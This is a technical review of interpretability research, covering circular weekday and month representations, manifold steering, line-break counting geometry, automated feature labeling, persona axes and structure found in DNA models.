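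The patch that Engels and colleagues designed acts on the token that names the starting day. Suppose the prompt is "Two days from Monday is" and the aim is to make the model start from Thursday. They take the activations at the starting-day token for all 49 prompts, at one layer, and compute their average x̄ and their top five principal components, W. They fit the circular probe P described earlier, which maps those five components to a point on a circle. Then they discard Monday's activation and write in its place

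x* = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(c − PWx̄),

where c is Thursday's point on the circle and P⁺, the pseudoinverse of P, turns a point in the plane back into five components. Reading x* with the probe returns exactly c, and everything outside the plane of the circle is the average over all the prompts. No activation from a real Thursday prompt enters the calculation. The patch therefore tests whether a position on the circle is enough, by itself, to make the model answer Saturday instead of Wednesday.

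They ran 294 such patches for weekdays and 1,584 for months at every layer. They also replaced the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day, which they treat as the upper bound on the effect of a patch at that token. In early layers, the circular patch moved the scores almost as far as replacing the whole activation. It usually did better than replacing just the top five components, probably because replacing only those components leaves the rest of Monday's activation in place. The effect disappears after layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the starting day to the last token of the prompt.

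This probe needs labels, so Engels and colleagues repeated the test in Mistral with the plane that their clustering of SAE features had found at layer 8, although they still used labels to place the days within it. They subtracted the target answer's score from the original answer's, so a negative number means the patch worked. At layer 8 the average was −2.01 with the SAE plane and −2.58 with a probe fitted to the prompts, which correspond to odds of about 7 to 1 and 13 to 1 in favour of the target. When they reused both at layer 6, the fitted probe had no effect (0.03), while the SAE plane still gave −2.32. This is good evidence for the search without labels, because a plane that works across neighbouring layers is more likely to be one that the model maintains than one that happens to suit 49 prompts.

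They also wrote in positions that no weekday produces, at 100 angles and at distances from the center ranging from zero to twice the circle's radius. The highest-scoring answer depended on the angle, as expected if the angle encodes the starting day. But this doesn't show whether positions between two days mean anything, because the highest-scoring answer has to switch from one day to the next at some angle.

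Engels and colleagues suggested that these positions encode the time of day. They gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and projected the activations at layer 30 onto the weekday plane. The early versions lay slightly towards Sunday and the late versions slightly towards Tuesday. They did not use patching to test whether the model used this difference.

### Steering along a fitted curve

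In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) examined what happens as activations are moved from one day to another. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded activations at layer 28 of 32. They averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer, reduced them to 64 principal components and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages in calendar order. This curve represents the answer, whereas Engels and colleagues had changed the representation of the starting day.

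They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. Each output lists a probability for each of the seven days and one for all other words combined. Taking the square root of each probability turns the list into a point, and the ordinary distance between two such points is the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. The weekday outputs also form a loop, because the model puts most of the probability on one day and much of the rest on its neighbours.

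They then steered the model by moving the layer-28 activation from one day's average to another's in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line, for each pair of days, and recorded the output at each step. Along the curve, the probability passed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle some unrelated words became more likely than any day. To quantify this, they measured the distance from each output p to the nearest output q on the second curve as −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ), and summed these distances along the path. They did the same for months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages.

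| Task | Departure from normal outputs, along the curve | Departure, straight line | Correlation with output distance, along the curve | Correlation, straight line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The last two columns compare distances between activations with distances along the output curve. The correlations are 0.99 or higher, but a curve drawn through random points would also score well. If the averages were random points in 64 dimensions, neighbours on the curve would all be about equally far apart, so distance along the curve would be roughly proportional to the number of steps between values. So is distance along the output curve, because the outputs mostly favour one answer each, and the two distances would therefore correlate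 almost perfectly.

The steering results are better evidence, though some of the smoothness comes from the method. The curve passes through or close to the average activation for Tuesday, where the model answers "Tuesday" because of how the researchers chose the activations. A curve through the same seven averages in a scrambled order would also pass from one normal activation to the next. Comparing the two curves would show how much the calendar order contributes.

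Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They picked a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it, without using the activation curve as a target. The paths they found resembled the activation curve more than a straight line did (R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays, and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages). The search wasn't fully independent, because it was limited to the first 32 of the principal components used to fit the curve. The result still shows that the curve isn't just one of many equally good paths.

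Wurgaft and colleagues obtained similar results on a five-by-five grid of words that Llama learned from the prompt, as in the experiments by Park and colleagues. Steering along one direction of the fitted surface moved the predicted position vertically and left the horizontal position unchanged. In a small network trained to predict video of a car in a valley, steering along a curve moved the car smoothly uphill, while steering along a straight line produced a blurred car. These decoded video frames are the real evidence for this network. The correlation of 0.99 between distances along the two curves means little, because Wurgaft and colleagues calculated the "output" probabilities from distances between the activations themselves.

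Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a plain-language account of the weekday experiment, presents curves like this as a "practical blueprint" for steering models. Wurgaft and colleagues are more careful about the method's limits in their paper. They could fit the curves only because they knew the order of the days, and they note that a method that doesn't need this knowledge would apply much more widely. All their experiments also changed the output directly, and they leave the quantities a model computes on the way to an answer for later work.

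### Between the days

The stretches between the days on such a curve come from interpolation. Gupta and colleagues tested whether these stretches mean anything, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B.

They gave the model sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." and fitted the same kind of curve to the activations of the weekday token, this time at layer 2. They moved the activation around the ring in equal steps and recorded the output and the activation at layer 28. The output hardly changed near each of the seven days and changed quickly between them, whereas equal steps along a continuous scale should have roughly equal effects.

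They then measured sensitivity, meaning how much a tiny change at layer 2 alters layer 28. Earlier research had found that models respond weakly to small changes around activations that occur in normal use, and more strongly elsewhere. The map of sensitivity had seven low regions, each centred on a day and stretching outwards from the middle of the ring like a spoke. These regions were clearer for small steps along the ring than for changes in all directions together. For steps along the ring, sensitivity was 3.7 times as high between the days as at them in Llama, 6.7 times in Mistral 7B and 1.34 times in GPT-2 XL. For all directions together, the ratios were 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01.

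Part of the pattern comes from the scores for the weekday names. When Gupta and colleagues removed these names from the output, the seven steps got smaller but remained. They acknowledge that nobody fully understands why models have such regions, or knows whether low sensitivity reliably identifies activations that occur in normal use.

Their other tests looked for inputs that would have activations between those of two days, starting with the time of day. If the ring ran continuously through the week, each hour would take up 360°/168, or about 2.1°, and 11 p.m. on Wednesday would be about 24° from noon on Wednesday. In sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}", the clock time moved the weekday's activation by at most 6.3°, whereas neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Early times shifted it towards the previous day and late times towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had reported.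 But phrases that have nothing to do with time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size.

They then gave the model openings such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the hour it predicted next. If the ring encodes time, moving Wednesday's activation halfway to Thursday should shift the predicted hour by about 12 hours. The actual shift was less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. They also moved the activation the same distance along a direction outside the ring, the average difference between activations for late and early times. This made the predicted hour 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on which way they moved it. The weekday's activation therefore contains the time of day, but the model doesn't read it from the ring.

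Positions between days might instead encode uncertainty about the day. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", with five levels of confidence, and recorded the activation at the final full stop. As the two days became equally likely, the activations moved towards the centre of the ring along the spoke of one day or the other, not along the arc between the days. Their distance from the centre fell by 21% to 27%. This pattern was clear for days two or three apart. The spokes of neighbouring days are too close together to separate cleanly, so the test is weakest for the arcs between them, which are the ones the time-of-day hypothesis concerns.

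Finally, they examined 32,799 pieces of web text that end in a weekday. In the raw data, activations for the same day typically lie 0.65 ring radii from their centre, while neighbouring days are 0.90 apart, so a plot would suggest that text fills the whole ring. Most of this scatter is a shift that the preceding words would have applied to any day. They measured the shift by replacing the weekday in each text with each of the other six and averaging the activations of the seven versions. When they subtracted this average, the scatter fell to 0.23 radii and seven separate clusters appeared.

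### Why the steering layer matters

Wurgaft and colleagues found that steering produced smooth changes, while Gupta and colleagues found that it produced changes in steps, although both used Llama-3.1-8B and the same kind of curve. One group steered at layer 28, close to the output, and the other at layer 2.

A simple calculation shows why steering close to the output should look smooth. Suppose the output layer gives each day a score of 6 times the dot product between the activation and that day's position on a circle of radius 1, and gives one unrelated word a fixed score of 2. At Monday's position, Monday gets about 81% of the probability, and Sunday and Tuesday get 8.5% each. Halfway along the arc to Tuesday, Monday and Tuesday get 48% each. The probability shifts smoothly between them, although nothing in the calculation represents a time between Monday and Tuesday. The straight line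 from Monday to Thursday passes close to the centre of the circle, where every day's score is low. At its midpoint, the unrelated word gets 41%, and Tuesday and Wednesday get only 19% each. The calculation therefore reproduces both the smooth change along the curve and the odd outputs on the straight line, with only seven fixed directions for the days.

The activation at layer 2 still has about 29 layers to pass through, which can amplify some differences and suppress others. Gupta and colleagues found that the contrast between days and arcs grew from layer to layer. When they repeated the comparison on the arithmetic prompts that Wurgaft and colleagues had used, steering the weekday token at layer 2 gave the staircase, and steering the last token at layer 28 gave the smooth curve.

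The two experiments also changed different things. In the arithmetic prompts, steering the weekday token produced the intended answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14, but had no effect by layer 22. Steering the last token had no effect until about layer 18 and worked 83% of the time by layer 31. The weekday token holds the starting day, which later layers still have to process, while the last token at layer 28 holds a nearly finished answer. The evidence favours Gupta and colleagues on what the arcs mean. Their result doesn't count against the steering method, which Wurgaft and colleagues proposed mainly as a way to change outputs without producing strange ones.

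The result may not extend beyond weekdays. There are only seven days and each has its own word, so a model gains little from representing anything in between. Gupta and colleagues leave concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, for future work.

### Six months after August, two ways

Neither kind of steering shows how a model gets from the starting month to the answer. The month circle suggests an obvious method, which is to add angles. Neighbouring months are 30° apart, so August, the eighth month, is at 240°. To find the month six months later, the model would add half a turn, or 180°. This gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of February. The end of the year needs no special treatment because 14 and 2 are the same point on the circle.

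As mentioned earlier, Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B instead adds 8 and 6 and then converts 14 into February. The addition also uses circles, but their periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers. On a circle with period T, the number n is at an angle of 360° × n/T:

| Period | August (8) | Six | Sum | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | the result is even |
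| 5 | 216° | 72° | 288° | it leaves 4 when divided by 5 |
| 10 | 288° | 216° | 144° | its last digit is 4 |
| 20 | 144° | 108° | 252° | it is 14 (or 34, 54 and so on) |

The long periods alone could identify the number, but less precisely. On the circle with period 20, 14 and 15 are only 18° apart, while on the circle with period 2 they are opposite each other. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the two neurons that handle period 2, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours, as this explanation predicts.

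To find where the addition happens, they used distributed alignment search, the label-based method described earlier, to find small subspaces that carry the starting month, the offset or the answer. Just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, they could swap the starting month or the offset between prompts at the last token of the prompt with over 95% success. Immediately after it, success at swapping the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points and the answer had appeared, so the model combines the two inputs in that feed-forward part. Circular probes found no weekday or month circle for the answer at that point, and they didn't find one reliably at the last token until layers 22 to 25. The layer-28 curve that Wurgaft and colleagues steered along therefore comes after the arithmetic.

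For the question "what is six months after August?", rotation would leave only February at layer 18, whereas addition would leave 14. Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant subspace from this question into an unrelated addition prompt, and the model answered 14. Across all the month prompts, the copied activations never produced a month and produced the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. The model may not compute the hundreds digit when the sums are small. Two questions whose answer is March gave different numbers if one sum was 3 and the other 15, although they would have been indistinguishable on a month circle.

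Some of the model's mistakes also fit this explanation. Llama answered some month questions wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", where the sum is 30. Copying its activations from these questions into an addition prompt still gave the correct sum in 63% of attempts. When the offset was at most a year, Llama answered 82% of the month questions correctly, and most of its errors were on questions that run past December. A model that first adds and then converts needs an extra step for those questions, and that step can fail, whereas rotation works the same way for all questions.

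To find the parts of layer 18 that do the adding, Feucht and colleagues then searched for neurons whose output lies largely in the subspace that holds the sum. They found 28, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer. Setting them to zero lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Setting all the layer's other feed-forward neurons to zero instead lowered it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups, one for each period. A neuron in the period-10 group responds to every tenth sum and adds to the circle with period 10. Sixteen of the 28 also passed the same test for months, and fifteen for weekdays.

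In the last experiment, Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these circles on addition prompts only, then used them to change answers about the calendar. For "What is four months after March?", moving the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June, and interventions of this kind worked across months, weekdays and hours. They had to enlarge the circles tenfold to get the effect, which they take as a sign that these circles alone may not fully control the later layers. They didn't work out how the model turns a sum of 14 into February, and they studied only Llama-3.1-8B and only questions that count forwards.

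### Which of the original claims hold

Engels and colleagues' strongest claim was that a circle is the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. Their patches showed that a position on the circle is enough to set the starting day or month, and that finding stands. Gupta and colleagues confirmed part of it in another model by steering the weekday token along the fitted ring, which changed the answers to weekday questions. But changing an input and getting a different answer doesn't show how the model combines the inputs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the month circle supplies the 8, and the rest of the calculation happens on other circles.

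Nobody has shown the same for Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B, the models that Engels and colleagues patched. Llama 3 8B may well work the same way, since it is closely related to Llama-3.1-8B, the model that Feucht and colleagues studied. The failure on 5 + 3 (mod 7), which Feucht and colleagues also found in Llama-3.1-8B, fits this explanation too. A model that adds ordinary numbers and has learned that the fourteenth month is February could answer calendar questions without a general method for taking remainders.

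The evidence from Llama-3.1-8B does not support the claim that the circle encodes continuous time. The shifts towards neighbouring days are real but small, phrases unrelated to time also cause them, and the model does not use them when it predicts the hour. Engels and colleagues were cautious about continuity, reporting that nearly all the points in their own plots sat at the seven days or twelve months rather than between them. Their definition of an irreducible feature doesn't require continuity, so the weekday circle still counts as one variable under it.

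### A curve whose use is known

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Anthropic, October 2025) traces both a shape and its use in a more ordinary task, Claude 3.5 Haiku's decision about when to start a new line in fixed-width text. In one prompt, the lines are 50 characters wide and the current line has 42, which leaves eight. The next word, "aluminum", takes up ten with its space and full stop, so the model predicts a line break. The model has to work out all of these numbers because tokens don't come with their lengths attached.

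The running count of characters lies on the rippling curve mentioned earlier. The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, and six principal components held 95% of the variance in these averages. When they removed this six-dimensional subspace, the model's predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also replaced the activation at a count of 42 with the average for another count, only within the subspace, and this changed whether the model broke the line.

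The evidence so far is like that for the weekday circle, but the researchers also found the component that reads the curve. To tell that the end of a line is near, the model must compare the character count with the line width, which it represents on a similar curve at earlier line breaks. An attention head compares two tokens by applying a learned linear transformation to each token's vector and taking the dot product of the results. If the model stored each number as a length along a single direction, the result would depend on the product of the two numbers. A count of 42 on a line of 50, with 8 characters remaining, would then give the same product (2,100) as a count of 35 on a line of 60, with 25 remaining.

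If the counts lie on a curve, an attention head can detect when a given number of characters remain on the line, whatever the line width. In the simplest case, the count i is at the angle ωi on a circle and the line width k is at ωk. If the head rotates the count forward by ωε, the inner product of the two is cos(ω(k − i − ε)), which is largest when exactly ε characters remain. The researchers found attention heads that rotate the model's actual curves this way, each with a different offset. One head alone would give similar results for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the sum of several heads separates them. The model then represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. A boundary fitted to average activations predicted real line breaks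 with an AUROC of 0.91.

The researchers also worked out how the model builds the curve. Several attention heads in the first layer each contribute an almost straight piece. Together the pieces form a curve, and heads in the next layer sharpen it.

An explanation this detailed predicts how the model will handle new inputs, and it suggested a test that patches on the curve alone wouldn't have. The heads involved in counting attend to the previous line break, but the researchers noticed that in some software files the same heads attend to the characters @@, which mark positions in lists of code changes. When they inserted @@ into the aluminum prompt without changing the line length, the heads attended to it, and this disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had a moderate effect. The few with a large effect were mostly code symbols,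 and strings that drew more attention away from the line break generally disrupted the prediction more.

This case was easier than the weekdays. The count takes 150 values in ordinary use, so the averages trace out the curve and the researchers didn't have to guess what lies between seven points. Line breaking is also common in the training text, and the model does it very well. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude because Anthropic doesn't publish its weights. But the researchers released an analysis of the same task in two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B.

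The way the researchers found the curve matters for finding unnamed variables. They first tried probes and patches and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent separately. Features from a dictionary trained without labels, similar to an SAE, led them to the right quantities. Dozens of these features seemed to be vaguely about line breaks, and the differences between them became clear only when the researchers tested them on text they had wrapped at known widths.

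### What a patch can prove

A successful patch shows that a subspace carries enough information, at that layer and token, to change the answer, but it is weak evidence about the shape of the points inside it. If a model stored the seven days at seven scattered points in a plane, writing Thursday's point in place of Monday's would still change the answer. To show that the shape matters, researchers need to change something that only the shape explains. The rotation in the line-breaking heads is an example, because it works only if the counts lie on a curve that the rotation maps onto itself.

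A failed patch shows only that the model doesn't use the shape at the token and layer tested. Feucht and colleagues recovered the circle for the starting day from that day's token at every layer, but steering experiments by Gupta and colleagues show that changing it there has no effect by layer 22. By then, the model has already copied what it needs to another token. A researcher who tested this token only at layer 22 would wrongly conclude that the model never uses the circle, although it does at layer 10.

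Patches can also create activations that the model would never produce. Engels and colleagues replaced everything except the circle with an average, which removed any backup copies of the starting day but may have left the model in an unusual state. Comparing a patch with one of the same size in a random direction partly guards against this problem. Checking that the effect is specific also helps. For example, removing the character count harmed only the prediction of line breaks.

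Methods that learn which subspace to patch need a further check. Distributed alignment search trains a subspace to produce the desired change in the answer, so its success on similar prompts is partly due to that training. Wurgaft and colleagues cite a 2025 result that meaningless explanations can pass such tests if descriptions of the model's parts can be arbitrarily complex. The experiment in which probes trained on addition changed answers about months is more convincing because the training included no months.

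To identify the algorithm, researchers need two candidates that predict different results for the same patch. The number 14 distinguished rotation from addition, because both end at February but only addition produces 14 first. An unnamed variable may have no candidate algorithms, and researchers can't specify a target point for it as they could for Thursday. They can still swap the contents of an unexplained subspace between two texts and look at which predictions change. This can suggest a name for the variable and show that the model uses it. It doesn't show why the variable has its shape, because a circle that the model inherited from word counts responds to a patch in the same way as one it developed to do arithmetic.

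## Structure that matched no existing label

To find out what an unexplained cluster, feature or curve represents, researchers propose a name and test it, and language models now do much of both. This lets researchers label thousands of clusters or features, but also makes it easy to set a test that a wrong name will pass. Models of DNA and proteins allow a stronger check, because researchers can compare the structure with biological measurements that don't depend on how anyone describes it.

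### From examples to a name

Peng and colleagues describe the usual procedure for labeling an SAE feature. A language model reads the texts on which the feature is strongest alongside texts on which it is weak, and proposes what the strong ones have in common. A language model then marks whether other texts have that concept, and the researcher measures how well the marks agree with the feature's activity. The same steps work for a cluster, with membership in place of activity. For a curve, someone compares texts from different positions along it, as Bhalla and colleagues did for measurement uncertainty.

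The result depends heavily on the comparison texts. Suppose a feature is active only on texts about curling, and the proposed name is "sport". The test uses 50 texts on which the feature is active and 50 random ones, two of which are about other sports. The marks agree with the feature on 98 of the 100 texts, although the name is far too broad. If 4% of all texts are about sport and 0.01% are about curling, the feature is active on only one in 400 of the texts the name covers. The error would be clear if the comparison texts were all about hockey and skiing, because the marks would then agree with the feature on only 50 of the 100.

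Some methods choose the name from a fixed list. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) trains an SAE on CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space, and names each feature using the text vectors of a large vocabulary, so it needs no language model to write descriptions. But some word in the vocabulary is always the closest match, so a concept that people have no word for would get the name of a similar, familiar concept. A freely written description of such a concept would at least score badly.

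The last step is to compare the named feature with something measured independently. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) does this for image models. It matches SAE features to attributes that people have marked in photographs, then creates pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird's belly changed from plain to striped. The features matched to "striped" should switch on and those matched to "plain" should switch off. This catches features that respond to something correlated with stripes, such as a background common in photographs of striped birds. Of the measures evaluated, only the paper's own matching score and this paired-image test reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. Larger dictionaries matched the annotations better but responded less accurately to the edits.

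### Tests that confirm themselves

Using one language model to name a feature and another to grade the name isn't circular in itself, since neither model decides when the feature is active. If the grader can use the name to predict the feature's activity on new texts, the name contains information about those texts. That success is only weak evidence of what the network has learned, as Heap and colleagues showed with features from random networks. The check becomes circular when the test depends on the same choices that produced the name or the group.

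Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, group tokens by whether each coordinate of their activations is positive or negative. They start from a seed token, collect the tokens with the most similar sign patterns, and split these into smaller groups. The seed "France" gives one group that contains "Paris" and another that contains "Spain" and "Italy". The seed also serves as the label, so nobody has to name what a group's tokens have in common. In one layer of Qwen 3.5-4B they found 682,323 groups, with a median size of 18 tokens. They could tell a group's members from random tokens with an average AUROC that rounds to 1.000.

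Meaningless groups of tokens would also get a high AUROC. Suppose activations have 2,560 coordinates, each equally likely to be positive or negative at random, and we pick any 18 tokens. By chance, at least 15 of the 18 will share a sign on about 19 coordinates. If every token is scored by how often it matches the majority sign on those coordinates, the 18 chosen tokens average 84% and all others average 50%, which gives an AUROC of about 0.99. Nalagatla and colleagues guard against this by keeping a group only if its shared pattern is stronger than in matched random groups. The evidence comes from that test, and the AUROC adds little. In a harder test, they derived features from isolated tokens and applied them to running text, where the average AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.96 depending on the model.

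Every procedure that ends by describing variables in words can miss the unnamed ones it was meant to find. If people have no concept for a variable, the language models trained on their writing probably have no good description for it either. The description they give scores badly, and a researcher who keeps only well-described features discards the variable.

### Agents that search and name

In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) use language models that can run experiments for the whole process. For each feature, an agent starts from a first description, writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, and runs them through the model. It scores the description on seven measures, including another language model's judgement of coherence, then revises it.

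These tests can correct mistaken descriptions. The first description of one Gemma-2 feature was "knowledge and understanding" expressions about technology, but the tests showed that it responds mainly to informal French. For another feature, the agent found that "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research" fit about equally well, so it flagged the feature as having several meanings.

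The overall comparison is less convincing. A revised description ranked above the first one for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But the agent could revise each description up to four times, and if five equally good versions were ranked at random, a revised one would come first 80% of the time. The agent also writes the test texts with its own description in mind, so it may never test other kinds of text that activate the feature.

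Another agent looks for features worth describing by comparing their activity on groups of prompts, such as prompts in different languages, Python code, mathematics and harmful requests. A language model then keeps only 0.2% to 4% of the candidates. The statistical tests use the group labels, so the categories were known in advance and only the matching features were new, although Marin-Llobet and Ferrando describe the method as unsupervised discovery. They also report that the surviving features respond more strongly to their own category than to random prompts, but the search selected them for that property. The team ran all of these checks itself.

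### Word clusters in BERT

In an older study, *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022), Dalvi, Khan and colleagues measured how many of the clusters they found in BERT, a 2018 Google language model, matched existing labels. They sampled 250,000 sentences of news and left out function words, words that occurred only once and words that occurred more than ten times, which left about 210,000 tokens. At each layer they merged the most similar activations step by step until 1,000 clusters remained. They chose 1,000 by trial because two standard methods for choosing the number gave unreliable results.

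Three annotators then read 279 randomly chosen clusters from the last layer, along with the sentences in which the words occurred. They judged 243 (87%) meaningful, with fairly good agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61). Because the annotators could see the words, clusters of similarly spelled words also counted as meaningful, so the 87% includes shallow groupings such as words that share a suffix.

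To find out which clusters matched existing categories, Dalvi and colleagues compared all 1,000 with standard linguistic classifications. They counted a match if at least 90% of a cluster's tokens had the same tag:

| Existing classification | Share of clusters that matched |
| --- | --- |
| Parts of speech | 30% |
| Capitalisation | 23% |
| Semantic tags | 10% |
| Grammatical categories from a formal grammar | 9% |
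| Phrase types | 6% |
| WordNet (a dictionary of word meanings) | 4% |

A cluster can match several classifications, so the shares can't be added together. When Dalvi and colleagues merged the parts of speech into nine broad classes, the share of clusters that matched rose to 50%.

Many of the clusters that fit no standard tag were categories people already knew well. BERT separated decimal numbers used as percentages from those used for sums of money, while a part-of-speech tagger labels both "cardinal number". It also separated land animals from sea animals and flying ones. One cluster put "Mothers" and "Granny" together with "housekeeper" and "Maid", even though the sentences didn't indicate anyone's sex. This probably reflects how people wrote about these jobs in the training text.

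Dalvi and colleagues define a concept as a group of words that share a relation people can recognise. They acknowledge that BERT may have learned relations that people can't understand, but they count clusters based on such relations as uninterpretable. A variable unnamed in the stronger sense would therefore be among the 36 clusters that the annotators rejected, and the study doesn't distinguish it from noise. *ConceptX* (2022) develops the method further and matches clusters to linguistic categories automatically to save annotators' time. It comes from the same research institute in Qatar, so it is not independent confirmation.

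### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied the characters that a model can play. With Claude Sonnet 4's help, they listed 275 roles, from "editor" and "jester" to "hive" and "leviathan", and wrote five prompts for each. They asked three models the same 240 questions with every prompt, collecting 1,200 answers per role from each model. Another language model judged whether each answer was fully, somewhat or not at all in character. They averaged the middle-layer activations over the answers that were in character, then ran PCA on the resulting 377 to 463 vectors per model.

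Lu and colleagues named the components by looking at which roles lay at each end. On the first component, "bard", "ghost" and "leviathan" were at one end and "evaluator", "reviewer" and "consultant" at the other, so they interpreted it as distance from the helpful Assistant that companies train chatbots to be. The roles fell in a similar order in all three models (pairwise correlations above 0.92). Later components were harder to name. The second seemed to run from collective beings to individuals in Qwen and Llama (correlation 0.89), but not in Gemma. Lu and colleagues put question marks after their names for the third.

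They also had a check that the naming couldn't influence. They had left the model's ordinary answers, given without a role, out of the PCA. When they projected these answers onto the first component, the answers fell almost at the Assistant end, 3% of the way in from the edge of the range. On the other nine components they checked, the answers fell between 27% and 50% of the way in. Steering also supported the interpretation. Pushing activations away from the Assistant end made the models more willing to take on other identities, and pushing further often produced a mystical, theatrical style of speech.

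As with the word lists behind the weekday circle, the list of roles shaped the result, since PCA can't find a dimension of character along which the 275 roles don't vary. The grading probably also contributed. A role got two vectors if some answers played it fully and others only somewhat, and an answer in which the model still called itself an AI could count only as "somewhat". Based on the number of vectors, at least 102 roles had two in every model. Part of the variance on the first component may therefore reflect how Lu and colleagues divided the answers. Their steering experiments avoid this problem by using a different direction, the average of the ordinary answers minus the average of the fully played roles. This direction and the first component had a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer.

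Chatbot developers already knew that their models have a trained default character, but it was not obvious that closeness to this character would be the largest difference among hundreds of roles. The axis also appeared in the version of Gemma without chatbot training, although Lu and colleagues gave that version answers written by the trained one. The components they found account for only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations on ordinary chatbot answers. The evidence covers models from three companies but comes from one team.

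### The tree of life in a DNA model

Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute, predicts the next letter in a DNA sequence and was trained on DNA from all domains of life. Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025) compares the model's activations with the evolutionary relationships between more than 2,400 species of bacteria. Biologists have estimated these relationships as a tree, using mutations in 120 genes, and the distance between two species is the total length of the branches that connect them.

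The researchers picked stretches of 4,000 letters at random from each genome instead of comparing the same gene across species, because similar sequences give similar activations whatever a model has learned. They averaged the activations over the second half of each stretch, then measured the distance between species in three ways. The simplest was cosine distance. For the second, they linked each species to its 27 nearest neighbours and added up the steps along the shortest path, as Modell and colleagues had done for calendar years. For the third, they trained a projection onto ten dimensions so that distances there would match the tree. The projection gave a correlation of 0.98 on the species used to train it and about 0.9 on held-out branches of the tree.

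This is good evidence that Evo 2's activations reflect how closely species are related. It does not count as finding an unnamed variable, because the researchers had the tree from the start, and Goodfire calls the approach supervised. The geometry may also have a simple explanation. The researchers could predict positions in the ten-dimensional space, with a correlation of about 0.9, from how often each combination of up to four letters occurs in a genome. Related bacteria have similar frequencies, so Evo 2 may be using them to recognise species. Karkada and colleagues explain the circle of months in a similar way. A stricter test would build a tree from the activations and compare its branching with the biologists' tree, since pairwise distances are a crude summary of a tree.

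Two participants in ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers, tried to reproduce the result in four and a half days on one graphics processor. *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026) sets their correlations beside Goodfire's:

| Distance compared with the tree | Goodfire | Reproduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine distance (rank correlation) | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Shortest path between neighbours | 0.78 | 0.38 |
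| Distance in the trained ten-dimensional space | 0.98 | 0.50 |

The pair conclude that they reproduced the finding in outline, which seems fair for the trained projection, where the main classes of bacteria separated. The correlations are much weaker, though. They suggest that their species, drawn from three chunks of a public data set, covered the tree unevenly, or that the neighbour graph was poor. The graph can't be the main cause, because the correlation for cosine distance, which doesn't use the graph, fell furthest. The cause is probably the choice of species or the activations. The notes mention five samples per genome. If that means five stretches of 4,000 letters, each average covered only about 0.5% of a typical bacterial genome, compared with about 5% for Goodfire. The last row is a direct comparison, because Goodfire reports that its 0.98 came from the training species, not from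 held-out branches as the pair say.

### Fragment lengths in blood

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* comes closer to discovery. The company Prima Mente trained its model Pleiades on human DNA sequences and methylation, the chemical marks that help control which genes are active. It then used Pleiades to build a classifier that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood. Earlier research had linked the disease to methylation, so the researchers expected the classifier to rely mainly on methylation.

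The researchers trained an SAE on the model's last layer and estimated how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with the length of the DNA fragments. The lengths lay along a U-shaped curve on the first three principal components. They took its bends as a sign that the model treats certain lengths specially, such as 167 letters, the length of DNA wound around one protein spool plus a short linker. However, the post reports the curvature at 167 letters as a minimum in one passage and as a peak in another.

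The team then tested the idea directly, without the network. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. They kept the 11 that were consistently useful when they resampled their 81 training patients and controls. A simple classifier built on these 11 had an AUROC of 0.78 on 25 people from a separate study. Classifiers built the same way on methylation or on the cell types that the DNA came from scored 0.55 and 0.54. The final classifier, which combined all three types of measure, scored 0.51 on Parkinson's disease, so it doesn't detect just any brain disease.

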